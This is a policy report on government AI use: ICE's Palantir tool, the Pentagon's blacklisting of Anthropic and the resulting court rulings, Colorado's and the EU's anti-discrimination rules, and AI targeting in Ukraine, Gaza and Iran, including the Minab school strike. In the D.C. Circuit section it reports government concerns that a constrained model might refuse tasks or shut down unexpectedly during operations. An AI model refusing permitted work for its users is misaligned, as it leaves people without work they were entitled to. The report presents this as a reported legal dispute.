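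A shortage of analysts used to limit what an agency could do with this information, but AI has lowered the price of analysis. In a hypothetical case, an analyst needs two hours to work out from someone's movements, purchases and posts where they live, work and worship. Profiling 100,000 people would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 analysts working for a year. If a language model could write each profile for 10 cents, the whole set would cost $10,000. If 2% of the profiles were wrong, they could mislead officials about 2,000 people. AI can also translate and summarise intercepted messages that no analyst would have had time to open.

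Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already uses software of this kind. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described ELITE, a tool that the company Palantir built for ICE. It maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. The addresses come from government records, including the health department's, and apparently also from CLEAR, a commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells. An ICE officer testified that officers had used the tool in Woodburn, Oregon, where agents arrested more than 30 people in October 2025. Agents who rely on a wrong score may go to the home of someone who has nothing to do with the case.

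Some of the firmest American limits on police AI are local. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and about 20 other cities followed, though some later relaxed their rules. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had arrested because of a false match, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based on facial recognition alone. A city has no foreign rivals, so R is zero, and the results of its policies affect its own voters. But cities cannot bind federal agencies, and the Trump administration is trying to overturn state laws on AI.

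### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer. Most of what happened next is undisputed and appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

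Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not check whether the military followed these written exclusions, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while the exclusions were in force.

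In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its two exclusions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He called military AI a race that the faster side would win, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. This reasoning fits the prediction that a lead in AI makes a government less willing to limit the technology. Hegseth thought the American advantage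 depended on speed, so he saw any condition that might slow the military as a gain for China and other rivals.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

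Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

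### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military systems within hours of Trump's order. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and weapons. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater".

A few days later, after criticism from users and its own employees, OpenAI said it had added stronger wording that barred the military from "intentionally" using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon agreed that the ban covered deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. xAI had already agreed to any lawful use, and Google reportedly did so in April, with wording that discouraged both of the uses Anthropic had excluded.

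The Pentagon thus accepted a written limit on surveillance from OpenAI days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. The terms differed, since OpenAI tied its limit to existing law, and the word "intentionally" could allow collection like that under Section 702, which gathers Americans' messages without targeting them. Even so, the agreement makes it less plausible that the Pentagon objected to every limit a supplier might write.

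### The August ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising official policy, and had not given it a chance to respond first.

Lin relied heavily on what officials did around the time of the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed it, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." From April, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model to protect computer networks. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would have done neither.

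The Pentagon had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The company gave evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government no longer disputed this. The law in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She set aside the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, though the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

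### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation and in April refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The judges weighed what they called an active military conflict involving the country against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

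On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends on the wording of a 2018 law on government purchases, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it had refused government users before. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length.

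Katsas answered the point about installed models by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. He also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulating AI.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
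|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because of a refused contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's rights | Did no harm, since the company had a hearing later |
| The designation | Struck down | Stands |

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, explains her reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts" carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any supplier that enforced a restriction the Pentagon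 disliked could become a national security risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Henderson's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, but the majority has the stronger argument about its wording, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the older law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so the two rulings are compatible on that point, but they conflict over whether the government was punishing speech.

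On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

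### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon said throughout that it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had excluded. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company setting the limits, which it said was a matter for elected officials and the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

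Michael also had practical worries. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. In January an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an overseas operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether the software would keep working.

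Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic might add "new red lines" later. The appeals court took this seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

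Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Some people with no stake in the Pentagon's victory also dislike a supplier setting the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls this "reverse regulation", in which private companies dictate how public institutions may use a technology. Companies are unelected and can change their terms at any time.

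These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. But they do not explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes parts for the army could not use it for unrelated work. If the Pentagon truly wanted neither use, it would have lost nothing directly by giving them up, though it risked losing certainty about how the software would behave and the principle that suppliers do not set terms.

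Rivalry explains part of the dispute. Hegseth's January order shows that he thought conditions on AI would slow the country down in a race. But Trump's attack on a "woke" company and Lin's findings about retaliation point to domestic politics, which had little to do with China. The government also tried to stop its own military from using a model that it considered excellent, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect a lead.

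### Does existing law set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument is persuasive only if the law prevents mass surveillance. No federal statute defines "mass surveillance," and what the law allows depends on how the government gets its information.

| Activity | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Wiretapping an American inside the United States | A warrant or a FISA order |
| Searching stored Section 702 messages for an American | No warrant under the statute, though one judge has disagreed |
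| Buying Americans' location or internet records | No warrant under any federal statute |
| Using AI to combine bought records into profiles | No specific limit |

Parts of the Pentagon have already bought such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought location data from phones, including Americans' phones. It did not think it needed a warrant, but said it had searched the American data only five times in two and a half years. The NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in a letter released in 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet use.

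Executive orders and internal rules add some protection. Military intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only for an authorised purpose, and may not monitor people solely because of what they say or believe. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported only a small number of searches, which suggests that such rules can have an effect. But a president or defense secretary can rewrite these rules without asking Congress, just as they can rewrite the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons.

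Courts do not fill the gap very well, because people seldom know that an agency has studied their data. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. This secrecy keeps w low even in a country with independent judges.

Parnell was therefore right that much of what people would call mass surveillance is illegal, but wrong if he meant all of it. An agency could buy location data on millions of Americans and use a language model to sort those people by religion or politics, and "any lawful use" wording might allow this. Anthropic's exclusion would have prohibited this use of its models, and OpenAI's added wording may do the same for OpenAI's models.

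Congress could decide by law how the Pentagon may use AI from any supplier. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or letting AI kill without human authorisation. The bill had not become law by that autumn.

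## Rules against AI discrimination in Colorado and the European Union

In 2024 Colorado and the European Union (EU) each passed a law to stop AI systems from treating people unfairly, for example when they apply for a job or a loan. In 2026 Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed the part of its law that covers hiring, lending and policing. Officials in Washington and Brussels said that heavy rules would hurt the United States and the EU in the competition over AI.

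### What Colorado required in 2024

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Companies that built these systems and organisations that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" meant that a system could be discriminatory without anyone intending it.

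Organisations that used such a system had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year and after any major change. If they found that it had caused discrimination, they had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days. Most employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from the assessments.

### One job application under both laws

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees uses software to choose which of 1,000 applicants to interview. The software picks 180 of the 600 men (30%) and 72 of the 400 women (18%). It marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women because of children. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's, and American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. At the men's rate, the software would have picked 120 women, 48 more than it did.

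Under the 2024 Act, the yearly assessment should have exposed the gap. The company would have had to either show that breaks in employment predict poor work or change the software.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives a rejected woman several rights instead of requiring anyone to calculate these percentages.

| Stage | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company uses the software | Risk management and an impact assessment | No duty to test for discrimination |
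| When she applies | Notice that AI is involved | Notice, which can be a public posting |
| When the company rejects her | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal | An account of the software's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review |
| If the company finds discrimination | Report to the attorney general | No duty to report |

A job applicant can correct a wrong date in her employment history but not the score the hiring software gave her. The company must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the software's output. This is a better standard than the one in Shanghai, where prosecutors must justify departing from the model's recommendation. But a reviewer who looks at one application cannot see whether the software passes over women in general.

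Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* describes human review as a new right. But the 2024 Act already provided for it in appeals where technically feasible, so the new law added little to it beyond a stricter definition.

The new law is stronger in one respect. A woman who sues under existing discrimination law can hold both the company and its software supplier responsible, each according to its share of the fault, and neither can generally use a contract to shift its own liability for discrimination to the other. The company must also keep records for three years. But she has to suspect a pattern of discrimination before she can sue, and nobody is required to look for one. Federal agencies are less likely to find it, because President Trump told them in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about unintended unequal effects.

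Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem before enforcement begins. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Washington's campaign against the 2024 Act

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" with as little regulation as possible. Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that 50 sets of state rules would slow its companies. The only state law he named was Colorado's, which he said might force AI models to "produce false results"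 to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the Colorado Act, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, the first time it had sought to join a challenge to a state AI law. The department objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintended unequal effects but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

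Three days later a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend deadlines because legislators might soon change the Act. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

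The claim about false results is weak when applied to hiring. An applicant's score predicts something the employer has chosen to value, and different reasonable choices produce different scores. The Act also prohibited only unlawful effects, so an employer with a good business reason for a test could normally keep using it. The equal protection argument is more serious, because a company worried about unequal results might adjust its scores by race or sex, which could be illegal.

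### Did federal pressure change the law?

Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the repeal was probably a response to the lawsuit and the order. Polis signed the new law five weeks after xAI sued, which fits that explanation. But he had expressed reservations when he signed the original Act, and he had also supported a Republican plan to stop states regulating AI for ten years. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes two failed attempts to amend the Act in 2025. The second was in a special session that Polis had called partly for that purpose, but legislators could agree only to delay the Act from February to June 2026.

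Legislators were already preparing another rewrite when the Justice Department intervened, and the Miami Herald reports that both the technology industry and groups that wanted regulation had criticised the Act. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement. Colorado would therefore probably have weakened the law without federal pressure. That pressure may have made legislators act faster and cut more, since they removed the duties that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked.

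Colorado competes with Texas and Utah for employers, and a governor who restrains AI mainly stands to lose employers to those states. The people whom AI software wrongly rejects are voters, but they put little pressure on the governor because most will never learn why they were rejected.

Rivalry with China does not fully explain the Trump administration's position either. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate linked the lawsuit to "America's success in the AI race", but his colleague Harmeet Dhillon said in the same announcement that Colorado was making companies infect their products with "woke DEI ideology". That complaint does not depend on competition with China. Trump's order also told officials to leave state child safety laws alone in their plans for national legislation, although those laws burden AI companies too, so the administration seems to accept such burdens when it likes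 the rules.

### Can Washington override state AI laws?

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them (pre-emption), as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) points out. Congress has been reluctant to override them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of the ten-year moratorium that Polis supported, and an attempt to add it to a defence bill later that year also failed.

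The order therefore told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its existing powers override state laws that change AI's "truthful outputs". The commission published a proposed statement in July 2026, almost four months late. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) argues that the proposal barely makes a case for overriding state laws, since a company could obey both Colorado's original Act and federal law by telling customers what it had done. Moriarty advised the commission's previous, Democratic chair, but his reading of the text is persuasive. He also notes that the proposal would increase regulation of AI companies by letting the commission sue developers who secretly give their models an ideological slant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) told the commission that it could not displace state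 laws that Congress had left in place.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Colorado's duties on employers would probably survive because they concern use, but it would be open to dispute whether the state could still require developers to document their systems.

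Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group campaigning for AI regulation. He called the plan a "generational mistake" because it would turn minimum protections into maximum ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the bill's attention to catastrophic risks but also opposed preemption. Trahan said the draft would protect workers without "smothering American innovation".

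In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would also override state AI laws, but they had not published a text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable point, since a start-up selling hiring software in 20 states would find it cheaper to follow one set of rules than 20. But a uniform law could be as strict as Colorado's first one, so the savings do not justify having no rules on discrimination.

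The details of Colorado's law are still in dispute. In October the attorney general's department published draft rules and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a grace period of at least 12 months after the rules are final. EPIC and two other groups complained that the draft would help companies avoid responsibility. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

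### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Colorado's laws mainly concern businesses. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, also limits what governments may do with AI, including some forms of domestic control. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They include:

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may rate people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
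- **Some predictive policing.** Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime, and the ban generally does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen.
- **Live facial recognition in public places by police.** There are exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, for stopping an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in listed serious crimes.

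Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority to use one of the exceptions, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Their country must also have passed a law allowing such use. The ban does not apply if police record the crowd and search the footage later. The Act classifies this as a high-risk use and requires safeguards, which are among the rules the EU has postponed.

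Hungary tested the bans within weeks, when its parliament outlawed Pride marches in March 2025 and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes listed in the Act. The police system compared still images with a database, so whether the law broke the ban depended partly on whether that system counted as live. Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not punish those who had taken part, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the AI Act.

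### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member country, so the EU had limited power to include it in the Act. If police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

This exclusion leaves outside the Act most uses of AI in which a government might fear losing to a rival. European armies can buy any targeting system, and intelligence agencies any surveillance tool, without considering the Act. EU governments accepted limits on uses where R, in the earlier condition for restraint, was close to zero.

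The exclusion also leaves a gap in protection against domestic abuses, because governments can describe many kinds of domestic control as national security. Chinese officials justify the surveillance platform in Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism. A European government that ran a similar platform through its intelligence service could argue that the Act did not cover the platform, though the government would still have to answer to national courts and the European Court of Human Rights.

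### What the EU postponed

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are the closest European equivalent to Colorado's original law. They cover AI in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Developers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, and design systems so that people can oversee them. Many public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

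In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to delay these rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and other practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
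| The EU AI Office's power to enforce rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Hidden markers in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

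The Omnibus weakened parts of the Act but strengthened others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus made it easier for organisations to process personal data to detect bias, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems for making certain sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

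But the delay to the high-risk rules may matter for longer than 16 months, because the Act largely exempts private companies' systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption can cover every hiring tool that a company sells before December 2027. The original Act set an even later deadline, the end of 2030, for AI in the EU's large migration and border databases, even though the foreigners in those databases cannot vote in national elections and have little other influence.

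Competition was part of the case for the delay. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act.

Europe also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses were worried about having to meet the August 2026 date without enough standards or guidance. This would have justified some delay even if Europe had had no competitors. It does not explain why the Commission and its partners let the standards fall so far behind, or why they postponed the duties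 instead of enforcing them gently at first.

### What do such rules cost?

Nobody has measured what it costs companies to comply with the main duties in either law, because those duties have never taken effect. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had not published an estimate of the compliance costs of its new rules.

The European Commission published a cost estimate for the AI Act in 2021. It estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. A small company could pay much more if it needed a new quality management system, which the researchers behind the estimate priced at €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of technology regulation, calculated that the Act would cost the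 European economy €31 billion over five years. The Commission's researchers replied that this calculation didn't account for how much of the required work many companies already did.

Privacy law provides better evidence, because the EU has enforced its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared European companies with similar American ones and found that, two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the time the law took effect, and that developers launched about half as many new ones. These effects are large, and AI developers need data. But the GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal information, while Colorado's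 first Act covered only decisions that could change someone's life.

A rule can also cost companies little because they ignore it. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others probably did not use such tools, and some may have decided that the law did not cover them. Whatever the reasons, the low number offers little support for the claim that anti-discrimination rules are crippling employers or for the hope that they protect applicants.

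### Would stricter rules help China?

There seems to be no study of how anti-discrimination rules affect the balance between the United States or Europe and China. The timing makes a large effect unlikely so far. Europe was far behind before any of the AI Act's duties applied. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Companies might have invested less because they expected the Act, but Draghi also blamed expensive energy, a shortage of investment and a market divided by national rules.

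Within Europe, the Act does not favour foreign companies over local ones. According to the law firm Cooley, it applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU, so a Chinese or American supplier of hiring software must follow the same rules as a German one. The same was true of suppliers doing business in Colorado. Large companies can spread the expense of compliance over more customers, which may help large American companies compete with European start-ups, but that has little to do with China. Chinese companies must also follow their own government's rules on algorithms, personal data and political content.

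These laws also cover uses of AI that have little to do with most of what makes a country strong in AI, such as chips, electricity, researchers and money. A Denver employer that tests whether its software rejects too many women does not slow the training of models at American laboratories. The best argument on the other side is that fear of lawsuits could lead banks and hospitals to put off using AI for years, which could slow the growth of the economy and of the tax revenue that pays for armies. That is possible, but the loss would be slow and indirect, and neither Trump's order nor the Justice Department's announcement gave any figure for it.

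Trump wanted fewer AI rules so that the United States could keep its lead, and European leaders wanted simpler ones so that the EU could catch up. The American government tried to stop states from acting, while the EU kept its bans and set a new date for its other rules. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a lead made governments more willing to protect people. Politics probably explains the difference better than either side's place in the race does, because the EU already had strong privacy laws and the Trump administration opposed this kind of anti-discrimination rule in any technology.

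## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

The EU left military AI out of its AI Act, and no treaty deals specifically with it. In November 2026, members of a UN weapons convention met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most wanted to, but Russia and the United States objected, and the conference agreed only to two more years of talks that may not produce binding rules. Nine months earlier, on the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school while the US military was using an AI targeting system to work through more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

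### Weapons that pick targets and software that suggests them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, has worked this way since the 1990s. An AI targeting system proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to strike, though this difference matters less when they have only seconds to decide. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines satellite images with intelligence reports and shows an officer possible targets.

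Autonomous weapons and AI targeting software both save time. Targeting software can search through material in minutes that would take analysts hours, and an automatic gun on a warship can fire at an incoming missile before a sailor could react. Autonomy also lets an army fly more drones than it has trained pilots for.

In Ukraine, the main attraction of autonomous drones is that they resist jamming. Most small drones need a radio link to a pilot, and the enemy often blocks it just before the drone reaches its target. A drone that can recognise the target and steer itself no longer needs the link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that software that does this raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without the software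 and fewer than two with it.

### Use in Ukraine and Gaza

In most Ukrainian drones that use AI, a pilot chooses the target and the software only completes the attack, so they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. But in 2023 the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked Russian forces without a person choosing the target. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. The company wanted to sell drones and the intelligence service wanted help from allies, so both had reasons to exaggerate. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) think drones that strike independently have been used in a few places but not yet widely.

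Israel has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said the system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas officers had previously found about 50 a year.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that another Israeli system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although the army knew that roughly 10% of the marks were wrong. If those figures are right, the system wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, and a 20-second check would have caught few of those errors. The Israeli military disputed the report, saying that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently. No outsider has had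 enough access to determine which account is right.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Senior American officials said that Maven helped identify priority targets in Iran and choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, works with Maven, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

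### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths. It has identified 123 of the dead as children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with an American official. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

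The Pentagon has not published its report. The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the inquiry and published its findings in September. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, both summarise it. Erfan's headline overstates the findings, which put most of the blame on people. The errors built up over several years:

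1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database. That database went on listing the site as military.
3. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
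4. The military attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff did in minutes what used to take hours.
5. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

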